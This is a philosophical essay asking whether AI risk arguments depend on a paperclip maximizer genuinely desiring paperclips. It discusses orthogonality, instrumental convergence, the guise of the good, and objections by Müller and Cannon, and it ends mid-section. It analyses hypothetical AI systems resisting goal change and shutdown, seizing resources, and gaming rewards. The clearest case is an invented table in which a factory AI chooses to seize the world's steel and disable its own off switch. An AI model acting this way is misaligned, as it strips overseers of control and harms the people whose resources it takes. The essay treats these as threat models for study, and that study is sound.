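# Does AI risk depend on whether a paperclip maximizer really wants paperclips?

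## The paperclip maximizer and the claim that it wants nothing

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the example in the early 2000s, and writers on AI risk still use it to show how a machine with no ill will towards people could destroy them.

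People usually say that a paperclip maximizer "wants" paperclips. Some philosophers hold that to want a thing is to see something good in it. On that view, the machine does not want paperclips even though it is driven to make them, because it presumably sees nothing good in them. Whether this should reassure anyone who fears such a machine is a separate and harder question.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He argues that such an intellect need not share human motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel. Or its sole goal might be something arbitrary, such as manufacturing paperclips, and then it would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". It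 would resist because it could expect a change of goal to result in fewer paperclips, and it judges its actions only by that standard. In Bostrom's scenario, well-meaning programmers make a bad error in the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Paperclips are an arbitrary example. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes two other machines that would do as well, one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates the decimal places of pi forever.

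### The risk argument

The paperclip story illustrates a more general argument, which leaves paperclips out. The risk argument is the argument that very capable AI with goals that conflict with ours would seek power and could cause a catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a careful recent statement of it, which comes to roughly this:

1. People will build increasingly capable AI agents, meaning systems that have goals in the outside world and act in whatever ways they judge will best achieve them.
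2. High intelligence does not guarantee that an agent has any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. It is difficult to give an agent the goals its makers intend, or at least to be confident of having done so before the agent is at work in the world.
4. Power is useful for a very wide range of final goals, so an agent that reasons well about means will tend to seek it. (This is instrumental convergence.)
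5. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power could disempower or kill humanity, whether as a means to its goal or in the course of achieving it.

It follows that creating such agents risks catastrophe. Tarsney tries to defend only part of step 4, which other philosophers have recently attacked. He is unsure how much weight the full argument deserves, in particular because step 3 may be false.

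Bostrom's 2012 paper presents steps 2 and 4 as two theses and names them. The idea behind step 4 is older, and Bostrom credits two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. The orthogonality thesis is named after axes at right angles on a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, a possible agent can sit almost anywhere, since "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The thesis is easy to misread because it uses "intelligence" narrowly. Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence for short, and not wisdom or good judgement about what to live for. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates the thesis without a machine. If an alien came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have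 no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many.

The thesis is also a claim about what is possible. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He does not claim that paperclip maximizers are likely, but he thinks such a simple goal would probably be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

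Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom argues that a few instrumental values would help an agent to succeed with very many different goals, in many kinds of circumstances, so we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. His candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming smarter, having better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers, including Tarsney, group most of these under the heading of power.

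Together, the two theses imply that a machine built to calculate pi could be dangerous. More matter would let it build more computers and calculate more digits, and people might switch it off. Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The machine could behave well for years if cooperation produced the most digits, but it would stop once it expected to calculate more digits in a world without people.

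### The guise of the good

The doubt about whether a paperclip maximizer wants anything comes from the guise of the good, the philosophical thesis that whatever an agent desires or does intentionally appears good to it in some respect. Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* also states the thesis negatively: "If we don't see anything good in something, we don't desire to do it." Versions of the idea go back to Plato and Aristotle, and its English name translates a medieval Latin phrase.

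"Good" has a broad sense here. It includes the agreeable, the useful, the beautiful and the lesser evil, and the agent can be wrong in thinking that the thing has any of these qualities. The good in question does not have to be moral. Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good* that a psychopath is no counterexample, since a person indifferent to morality can still pursue what seems good to him in some other way.

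Orsi gives the example of getting up from writing, fetching some eye drops from the medicine cabinet, putting them in and going back to his desk. A brain scientist could explain this by what went on in his brain, and somebody else by an upbringing that taught him to do as doctors tell him. But we understand it as something he did by seeing that his eyes felt tired and eye drops seemed a good idea. This would hold even if he had picked up the wrong bottle and irritated his eyes, because the act only had to seem good to him.

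The main motive for the thesis is that asking people why they did something is usually asking what they saw in it, and if they can cite nothing, we don't understand the act. Tenenbaum, in a separate handbook entry, *The Guise of the Good*, recalls a case from Elizabeth Anscombe, a founder of modern philosophy of action. A man hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. When asked why, he says there is no particular reason, and we understand him no better than before. Defenders of the guise of the good conclude that a pursuit is intelligible only if the person sees some good in it, and many add that nobody can desire a thing without seeing some good in it. Many philosophers disagree, and the best-known critics, Michael Stocker and David Velleman, argue that people often want things in which they see no good. The defenders also disagree with one another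 about whether "seeing good" is a belief or something closer to a perception.

A mere drive, unlike a genuine desire, is a standing disposition to bring something about without seeing it as good. The standard example comes from a 1993 essay by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man who tries, other things being equal, to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He does not do this to hear music, news or anything else, and his state consists only of the disposition.

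Quinn concluded that the disposition might help to explain causally why the man turns on a particular radio, but that it does not make the act sensible. A man disposed to make paperclips instead, with a superhuman talent for planning, would be very close to Bostrom's machine. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" when he writes about the instrumental goals of AI because it suggests a felt tug that a person may struggle against. We wouldn't say, for example, that someone has a drive to fill out a tax return. A mere drive, as the term is used here, need not involve any felt tug.

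### From the denial to the risk argument

With these pieces in place, a line of reasoning suggests itself that would take some of the force out of the risk argument:

1. To desire a thing is to see something good in it.
2. The paperclip maximizer sees nothing good in paperclips.
3. So the paperclip maximizer does not desire paperclips.
4. The risk argument needs AI systems to have desires.
5. So the risk argument is weaker than it seemed.

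Line 3 is the claim that a paperclip drive is not a genuine desire, because the system sees nothing good in paperclips. It does not follow from the guise of the good alone. Someone who accepts premise 1 could argue instead that the machine plainly wants paperclips, so it must see some good in them, bizarre as that would be. Premise 2 rules this out, but its support is mostly a description of what such a machine is like. The online essay *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* gives a good description of this kind. It describes present-day AI as able to accomplish astonishing things while being indifferent to whether any of it is worth doing, and it identifies this as what goes wrong in Bostrom's thought experiment too.

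The argument has a second gap. Lines 1 to 3 concern one imaginary machine with a silly goal. Nobody has shown that a system pursuing human health by monstrous means could not see some good in health. If it did, the claim that it wants nothing would not apply to it. So even if the reasoning works, it covers only dangerous systems that are indifferent to their own ends.

We can set both points aside for the sake of argument. Premise 4 is the one that matters, because it alone connects a claim about desire to a prediction about what machines might do. If it is false, someone could accept the strictest form of the guise of the good, agree that the paperclip maximizer wants nothing, and have just as much reason to fear it as before.

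The case for premise 4 begins with how people state the risk argument. When Tarsney explains what it is to align AI, he speaks of getting AI systems to "want what we want them to want", and his definition of an agent includes having goals and beliefs. Some writers on AI risk mean such words literally. In a reply to critics in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals quite literally, and that Cappelen has argued with Josh Dever that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. If a reader takes these words literally, the claim that the maximizer wants nothing contradicts part of the risk argument.

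But an argument may not depend on the terms people use to state it. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes an endnote from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning that its states could really be about something. Bostrom thinks it could, but adds that the question seems irrelevant to the concerns of his book. He would presumably say the same about genuine desire. Whether he would be justified depends on what is meant by the claim that the machine wants nothing, which could mean two quite different things.

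The claim that the maximizer wants nothing might only be about how to describe it. The machine would still acquire resources and resist interference, as Bostrom feared, and the philosopher would object only to calling what drives it "desire". The radio man shows that this position is at least coherent. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that he has no desire to turn on radios, because a desire would give him some reason to turn them on and his disposition gives him none. (Their test for desire is whether someone is disposed to feel attracted to the thing, which is close to seeing good in it but not the same.) They still take his behaviour to be flexible and intentional. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. They also hold that a creature with no feelings at all could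 have states that played exactly the same part in moving it to act as desires do. Tenenbaum suggests that on Quinn's view the man's acts arguably would not count as intentional actions at all, but this dispute does not affect what the man does.

Or the denial might mean that a machine without genuine desire could not do what the story requires. Turning a planet into factories would take years of planning against human opposition, in circumstances that no designer foresaw. Perhaps nothing could keep that up without evaluative grasp, an understanding of what is worth pursuing and why, as opposed to knowledge of how to get it. Müller and Cannon raise a similar worry about intelligence rather than desire. They observe that an actual chess program optimises its play and knows nothing about the rest of the world, and they ask how it could ever step outside its digital board and threaten humanity's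 existence.

The two readings have very different consequences for line 5. If the denial is only about description, a defender of the risk argument can replace "desire" with "goal-directed behaviour", meaning behaviour that reliably steers towards an outcome and changes its means when circumstances change. None of the five steps then obviously fails, and no observation of the machine could settle whether "desire" was the right word. If the denial is about ability, it casts doubt on steps 1 and 4, because the agents they describe could not exist, or could not pursue their ends well enough, without seeing good in those ends. We can test this claim, at least in part, by observing what indifferent machines can do.

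Replies to the inference fall into three groups. The first, essentially Bostrom's, is that goal-directed behaviour is enough for the risk, since a system could greatly influence the world even if it met no philosophical standard for desire or full rationality. The second is that nothing can pursue an end with real intelligence without grasping the value of that end, so a machine capable enough to be dangerous could also ask whether paperclips were worth pursuing. The third is that a system that cares about nothing is less dangerous than one that cares about something. The talk *Desire homuncularism* raises this possibility, and connects the existential danger that AI may pose with Daniel Dennett's late suggestion that genuine minds consist of parts with their own simpler forms of caring.

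## The view that goal-directed behaviour is enough for the risk

The most direct reply to the denial is that the risk argument never relied on genuine desire. The word "goal" seems to imply desire, but on this view we can read it throughout the argument as a description of how a system selects its actions.

Whether this view holds depends on what each step of the risk argument requires of a goal. The most useful definitions for checking this are in Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy that divides the argument into six premises. Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

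### What "goal" has to mean at each step

Step 1 is that people will build increasingly capable agents. Carlsmith counts a system as an agent in the relevant sense if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Such a system models how its actions lead to outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. Its objectives are whatever those criteria favour. The criteria need not express a view about what is good. For example, a route-planning program rates routes by travel time, but people don't think it sees arriving early as good.

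Carlsmith requires only that a system come close enough to planning for us to predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. It need not literally plan, and people dispute whether even humans do. Any remaining difference between planning and behaving exactly as if one were planning therefore doesn't affect the predictions. If the denial that the machine really wants paperclips is only about how to describe it, that denial doesn't affect them either.

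The definition excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill, as well as a program that writes a business plan on request without choosing its words to advance any objective. It includes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. But AlphaGo fails a further condition that Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which requires a system's models to be good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as we can, what would happen if it resisted a shutdown, whereas AlphaGo models only the game of Go. This partly answers Müller and Cannon's question about how a chess program could ever threaten anyone. A chess program is harmless, whether or not it loves winning, because it models only the game.

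Step 3, that it is difficult to give a system the goals its makers intend, requires a stricter sense of "goal", because we have to distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal badly. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that loses money trading on the stock market. If it was trying to make money and misjudged a share price, its competence failed, not its objective. He compares a system with the wrong objective to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target.

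We can draw this distinction without mentioning desire, by asking what the system would do if we corrected its mistakes. If we gave the first trader accurate prices, it would make money. A trader whose real objective was to place as many trades as possible would trade more efficiently but keep losing money. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of the distinction and doubts that it is always deep. If necessary, he says, we could stop talking about alignment and speak only of unintended or catastrophic behaviour. Adding genuine desire would not make the distinction less vague, since we would still have to find out which outcome the system saw as good.

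Step 4, instrumental convergence, depends on what planning systems have an incentive to do. Carlsmith argues that if a strategically aware planner sometimes pursues objectives its designers did not intend, we should expect it by default to seek power in unintended ways too, because power is almost by definition useful for achieving objectives. He gives a small example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them. Neither team got any direct reward for touching the blocks and ramps in the arena, but the players learned to compete for these objects anyway. The hiders locked blocks in place to keep the seekers out of a room, the seekers used a ramp to climb in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp before the seekers could reach it.

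Carlsmith is unsure how much planning to ascribe to these players, so the example is weak evidence about planners. But it does show that even a minimal goal can make ramps worth seizing. The reward for staying hidden was enough, and we need not suppose that the hiders saw any good in hiding. Whether goals in general lead to power-seeking is also a mathematical question, and a later section covers the theorems on it.

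Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay. The contrast he needs is one of behaviour, though "trying" may sound like a word for desire. Unlike contamination, a power-seeking system would change its countermeasures when we changed our method of removing it.

Step 5 is that a superhuman system that seeks power could disempower or kill us. The philosopher John Searle rejected this step for reasons close to the denial. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that if we fear a machine with malicious motives, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real". He thought it could not be, because computers have no consciousness and therefore no beliefs, desires or motives.

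*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that Searle misunderstood the scenario. Bostrom was concerned with systems that get steadily better at planning and science, and that come to treat people as resources or competition simply by carrying out the actions their planning favours. He was not predicting that machines would become resentful and rebel. MIRI also quotes Bostrom's statement that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia" (conscious experiences). His endnote on "true intentionality" is also neutral.

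The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how a system could do great damage without ill will. If a system adjusts *n* variables to maximise an objective that depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a paperclip factory's controller might set the speed of the machines and the amount of cooling water the factory takes from the town's reservoir, with an objective that counts only paperclips. If a little more water always allows slightly faster production, the controller empties the reservoir. The town is harmed because the objective does not include its water, and the harm would be the same whether or not we said the controller wanted paperclips.

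### Orthogonality without desire

Step 2, the orthogonality thesis, looks harder to defend without appealing to desire, because its most familiar defence relies on a theory of desire. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, without acquiring any new motive. But this defence is awkward for someone who denies that the maximizer has genuine desires, because if action always requires a genuine desire, the maximizer never acts.

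Bostrom does not depend on Hume, however. He names three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and beliefs can sometimes motivate on their own:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring with it the particular beliefs that motivate, so that a machine could be as clever as you like and never form them.
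- It might be possible to build a very intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly plays the part that beliefs and desires play in us. Bostrom suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral name for such a system.

The same complaint applies to overriding desires, though we could replace them with "drives". It does not apply to the optimization process, which is a more extreme case than a defender of the risk argument needs. A paperclip maximizer with only a mere drive, like that of Quinn's radio man, would be far less alien than a system with no counterpart of desire at all. Bostrom does require that someone could build the alien system so that it was "motivated" to pursue any given goal. Since nothing in the system resembles desire, "motivated" can only mean here that it reliably steers towards the goal.

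Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. Some philosophers use "rational" to judge an agent's ends as well as its choice of means. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man might still be superb at prediction and planning, and therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

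Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral facts that nobody could fully grasp without being motivated by them. On his view, a machine could still have perfect instrumental intelligence and lack the faculty for grasping those facts. Someone who believes in evaluative grasp can say that this is what the machine lacks, and the orthogonality thesis still holds as long as planning does not depend on evaluative grasp.

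Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable if working out how to achieve it is not hopelessly hard. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, because it is contradictory. Nor is making an enormously complicated calculation about the whole universe come out at zero, because nobody could work out how. Making paperclips is clearly tractable, as he illustrates by comparison with people paid to make them.

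The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or self-deceived. Pursuing an outcome for its own sake adds no difficulty to the agent's thinking beyond working out which actions would bring the outcome about. Yudkowsky means this as a factual claim that could be false. He says it would be refuted if a paperclip maximizer could remain one only by being unable to notice how pointless paperclips are, and this blindness made it worse at thinking in general. The weak form might survive, because a rather dim maximizer would still be possible.

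### A maximizer made of factual questions

Yudkowsky argues that the maximizer could think without any view about value. Its thinking could consist of two questions of fact: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither question includes a word like "good", "better" or "ought".

Here is a small invented case. A system that runs a paperclip factory is comparing three policies.

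| Policy | What the system predicts | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as instructed | 10 million for certain | 10 million |
| Persuade the owners to build more factories | 90% chance of 50 million; 10% chance that they refuse and it makes 10 million | 46 million |
| Seize the world's steel and disable its own off switch | 30% chance of 1,000 million; 70% chance that people stop it first and it makes none | 300 million |

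The last column is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the second policy it is 0.9 × 50 million plus 0.1 × 10 million, or 46 million. The system picks the policy with the largest number in this column, so it tries to seize the steel. Every entry in the table is an estimate that may be accurate or inaccurate. None is a judgment that paperclips are good, that steel is better used as paperclips, or that the people who need the steel don't matter.

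The system can seem to change character while its goal stays the same. If it thought its chance of seizing the steel was only 3%, the third figure would fall to 30 million, and it would work with its owners to build factories. At a 4.6% chance, the two policies would be equally good for its goal. A machine like Bostrom's pi calculator could therefore cooperate for years and then turn on people after a change in only one of its estimates.

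The same procedure explains why the system would not reform itself. A fourth policy, in which it rewrote its own program to promote human welfare, would be listed with a small number of paperclips, so the system would not choose it. Yudkowsky stresses that the machine does not consider our values and reject them. It never computes the value of human life, so it does not disagree with us about that value even when it takes a person apart for raw material.

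Yudkowsky compares this picture with a simpler one, in which the maximizer has its own version of a value system and "makes more paperclips" plays the role for it that "is better" plays for us. On the simpler picture, someone could say that the machine does see good in paperclips, since it ranks outcomes as a person with strange values would. The picture made of factual questions fits much better with denying this. A philosopher who insists that the maximizer sees nothing good in paperclips can accept that picture completely, and on it the machine still tries to get the steel.

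An obvious objection is that a table cannot by itself make a system act. The system also needs a rule, "do whatever has the highest number beside it", and that rule is not a fact about the world. Perhaps following the rule amounts to treating paperclips as worth making. If so, the machine sees good in paperclips, in whatever thin sense the rule supplies, so it genuinely desires them and the denial that it wants them is false. Otherwise the denial is true. The machine does the same thing in either case. To challenge the risk argument, the objector would have to show that a bare rule could not keep a system going through the long and unpredictable work of taking over the world's steel. This is a claim about ability, and the table cannot settle it because it supplies the predictions ready-made.

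### Learning to pursue almost anything

The argument so far has concerned designs that might exist, but Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, looks at how people actually make AI systems. Most leading systems go through some form of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This includes commercial language models, which are trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning based on people's judgements of their answers. The engineers specify the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each action brings.

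Dung's version of orthogonality is that a system can learn to excel at more or less any reward function, though he allows for some limits, such as rewards that come too rarely for the system to learn from. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score. His best evidence comes from badly specified rewards. Game-playing systems often find a loophole that lets them collect points without playing the game as its designers intended. A system with superhuman skill may go round in circles forever because circling earns points, and becoming more skilled does not lead it to reconsider that goal.

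Dung uses a modest notion of a goal, on which ascribing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. In that sense, he thinks, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal.

It is not obvious that rewarding a system for making paperclips would give it the goal of making paperclips. Suppose that engineers reward a system according to the number of paperclips a camera counts. One system might come out of training aiming at paperclips, another at a high count on the camera, and a third at receiving the reward by any means. All three would do equally well as long as the camera worked and nobody could tamper with it. They would behave differently only later, when one of them got the chance to hold a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. Carlsmith notes that a system might also come to value power for its own sake because having power went with good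 performance during training. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals could remain stable in powerful systems, perhaps because training can properly supervise only goals defined directly on what a system senses. On this idea, the stable goals might not include human-friendly ones.

If reward does not fix a system's goal, Dung concludes more than his evidence supports. The evidence shows that a system can become very good at earning almost any reward, not that engineers could combine great ability with almost any final goal. But step 3 of the risk argument would then be stronger, because engineers could not choose a system's goal even by choosing exactly what to reward. The two sides disagree about which outcome a trained system steers towards, and they can do so without settling whether the system sees any good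 in that outcome.

Dung also acknowledges that we don't know whether just any reward function can produce broad competence in the real world, as opposed to skill at a game. If it can't, complex abilities would put some limits on goals. He adds that the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Some philosophers hold that a system trained purely to match given answers can't have goals at all.

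### The amoralist and the drive

Dung makes a separate argument about moral judgement that carries over well to desire. He considers the claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral. The claim assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. The last premise, strong moral internalism, is controversial but not a fringe view. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards some form of internalism, and 45% favoured the opposite view.

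Dung grants the strong form of internalism and replies with the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory, perhaps as a professor of moral philosophy, but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. When the professor says "I ought not to lie", he may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what others call wrong, or he may lack a real grasp of the concept. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it allows for a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

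We can extend his argument from moral judgement to desire, though he does not do so himself. In its strictest form, the guise of the good is likewise a claim about what counts as a desire. A machine that steers towards paperclips and sees nothing good in them is therefore as possible as the unmoved professor. The state that drives it would not be a desire, but this is no more comforting than learning that the professor was not sincere.

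Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, makes a similar argument against Searle, but about consciousness rather than seeing good. Searle has conceded that a computer program could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would have structures that function like beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", with "z" for zombie. He then turns to chess programs, which adjust how they evaluate positions by playing many games against versions of themselves. A program may come to value having both rooks on the same file in certain positions, and so begin to move them there, though no programmer told it to. It does this even though it has at most a z-desire to do so. Häggström sees no reason why a paperclip maximizer could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

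The extended argument has a weakness that Dung's original does not. When Dung's superintelligence fails to make sincere moral judgements, we can still explain what it does, because it wants paperclips. If we deny that it wants anything, we lose that explanation and need another. Anyone who extends the argument therefore has to show that a mere drive can produce the behaviour that a desire would. Häggström's chess program is some evidence that it can, within chess.

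The extension also assumes that the guise of the good is only a claim about what counts as desire. Some of its defenders might hold, more strongly, that an agent can't pursue an end intelligently without seeing good in it, much as a person can't drive without seeing the road. If they are right, the parallel with the amoralist fails, because a system that saw no good in paperclips couldn't pursue them intelligently and so wouldn't be as dangerous.

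### What the restatements cost

Most of these restatements, like Bostrom's original thesis, are about what is possible. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his thesis requires at least one possible agent with a given goal. It is not about what researchers would choose to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives the best argument for a claim of this kind. Anyone who says that no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal must also say that a being with that goal and unlimited resources would fail if it tried to design such an agent. They must also say that a whole society would fail, even with a million years and the best possible knowledge of AI. Both claims are very hard to believe when the goal is as simple as making paperclips.

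Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal could go with high intelligence, and still think that paperclip maximizers are unlikely. Showing that such an agent is possible tells us very little about how likely it is. People often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so it is easy to misread the thesis as claiming that we should expect no connection between intelligence and goals. Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that we could build, and that it is relevant to AI designers mainly as a warning. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, can accept the possibility and still suggest that learning about the world and learning to respond to ethical considerations tend to develop together, so that a superintelligence would by default acquire both.

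Arguments that the danger is likely therefore have to rest on other grounds, including Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build in than human values, what happens in training, and the commercial usefulness of systems that plan. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated about a 65% chance that people would be able to build strategically aware planners with advanced abilities by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. Together, these estimates imply about a one in thirteen chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems became feasible. He accepted that dangerous goals were possible, and his remaining uncertainty was about incentives, the difficulty of alignment and whether people would correct their mistakes in time.

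The other cost is that a loose enough notion of a goal fits almost anything. Armstrong says informally that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so that if it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. By that test a marble has the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl. Carlsmith attributes a better example to the AI researcher Katja Grace: a fire brings about much the same result from many different beginnings, and with some robustness. His own definition excludes fires because they do not model the world or plan. But he accepts that it may be hard to tell whether a given system plans, and he couldn't say whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft very well, was doing so. (Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour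 raises similar difficulties.)

The argument must use the same notion of a goal in every step. With the loose notion, step 1 is trivially true, since we already build machines that reach the same outcome from many starting points, but step 4 is false, since marbles and thermostats do not gather resources. With the strict notion, step 4 is at least plausible, and step 1 becomes a real prediction about what people will build. Anyone who supports step 1 by pointing to thermostats and then relies on it in step 4 has changed the meaning of "goal".

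Genuine desire is the wrong requirement to add to the definition of goal-directed behaviour. It too would exclude marbles and fires, but it would also exclude the system in the table, which can plan as far ahead as we like. Meanwhile, it might include a dog, which may have genuine desires, since it presumably sees something good in its dinner, but will never threaten humanity because it can't plan far enough ahead.

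## The view that pursuing an end intelligently requires seeing its value

The factory system in the table is a superb planner by stipulation. Some philosophers doubt that anything could plan so well across the whole range of human affairs without being able to ask whether its end was worth pursuing. If they are right, a machine that saw nothing good in paperclips would either be too limited to seize the world's steel or be intelligent enough to give up the project. We could then infer something about what the machine could do from the claim that it doesn't really want paperclips.

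The writers who come closest to defending this view mostly wrote about what intelligence is, how children learn to be ethical, and what it takes to master a concept such as kindness, rather than about desire. Their arguments differ a good deal in strength, and it isn't obvious which of them apply to an end as simple as making paperclips.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

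We believe the first premise because we imagine something like ourselves but much cleverer. This is general intelligence, and it fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only instrumental intelligence. The argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, and Müller and Cannon argue that it fails on either meaning.

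If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis looks false. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why they were doing it, and stop. A machine that outdid people in every domain should be able to do this too. Müller and Cannon consider four ways to save the thesis: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the revision. They reply that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

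If we instead mean instrumental intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis is safe, but it is less clear that the machine would escape our control. Müller and Cannon's reason concerns the frame of a problem, meaning whatever counts as relevant to it. They discuss Omohundro's imagined chess computer, whose only goal is to maximise its chess performance. Like Bostrom's pi calculator, it comes to seek resources and protect itself, and it might conclude that the safest way to win is to kill everyone. They point out that this computer is dangerous only because it has stopped treating chess as a matter of moves on a board. It can step outside its task and survey it, which they regard as a feature of general intelligence. They ask why a computer that can do this would stop before it saw the relevance of reflecting on its goal.

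They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. This may take a lot of thought, some of it about how to stay alive, but his problem stays roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what is important. She may decide to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. If we say both are just solving problems, we miss the difference between doing well within one frame and finding one's way among many.

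The general does differ from the soldier, but her example doesn't show what the argument requires. She gives up the battle to win the war, and she doesn't ask whether the war is worth winning. She is better than the soldier at finding means, over a larger area and a longer time. A paperclip maximizer could do the same, giving up a factory to gain a steel industry. The argument requires someone who sees the wider picture and gives up an end that they were pursuing for its own sake. People do sometimes lose faith in a cause they have lived for, so the ability exists, but the example gives us no reason to think that it comes with the general's kind of flexibility.

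AIXI is a mathematical formula for an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Müller and Cannon themselves say that systems like it have no room for revising the reward. AIXI therefore shows that we can describe, without contradiction, an agent with very wide competence that cannot reflect on its goals, though not that anyone could build one, since no real computer could run AIXI.

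Müller and Cannon develop the point with an imagined descendant of AlphaGo, "AlphaGo+++", whose only goal is to win at Go and whose instrumental intelligence is superhuman. They say that, on the usual view, it can think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that it should kill all humans. But it supposedly can't have ten other thoughts, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt her, that some goals are better than others, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

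Whichever view is right, some items on the second list belong on the first. A system that planned to dominate the world would have to know that stabbing people hurts them and that domination makes them suffer, since people resist both. The remaining items are judgements about what is better or more important. Most of the replies to Müller and Cannon depend on distinguishing whether the machine could make these judgements from whether the judgements would motivate it.

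Even if Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds, a good deal of danger remains. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk, but they deny that it would involve general superintelligence. A system could be far better than us at engineering, persuasion and strategy but hopeless at judging ends, and so fall outside Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The risk argument requires enough ability to disempower people, whether or not the system meets that definition, and nobody has shown that this includes the ability to judge ends.

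### Whether it would change its goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by going through the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raised:

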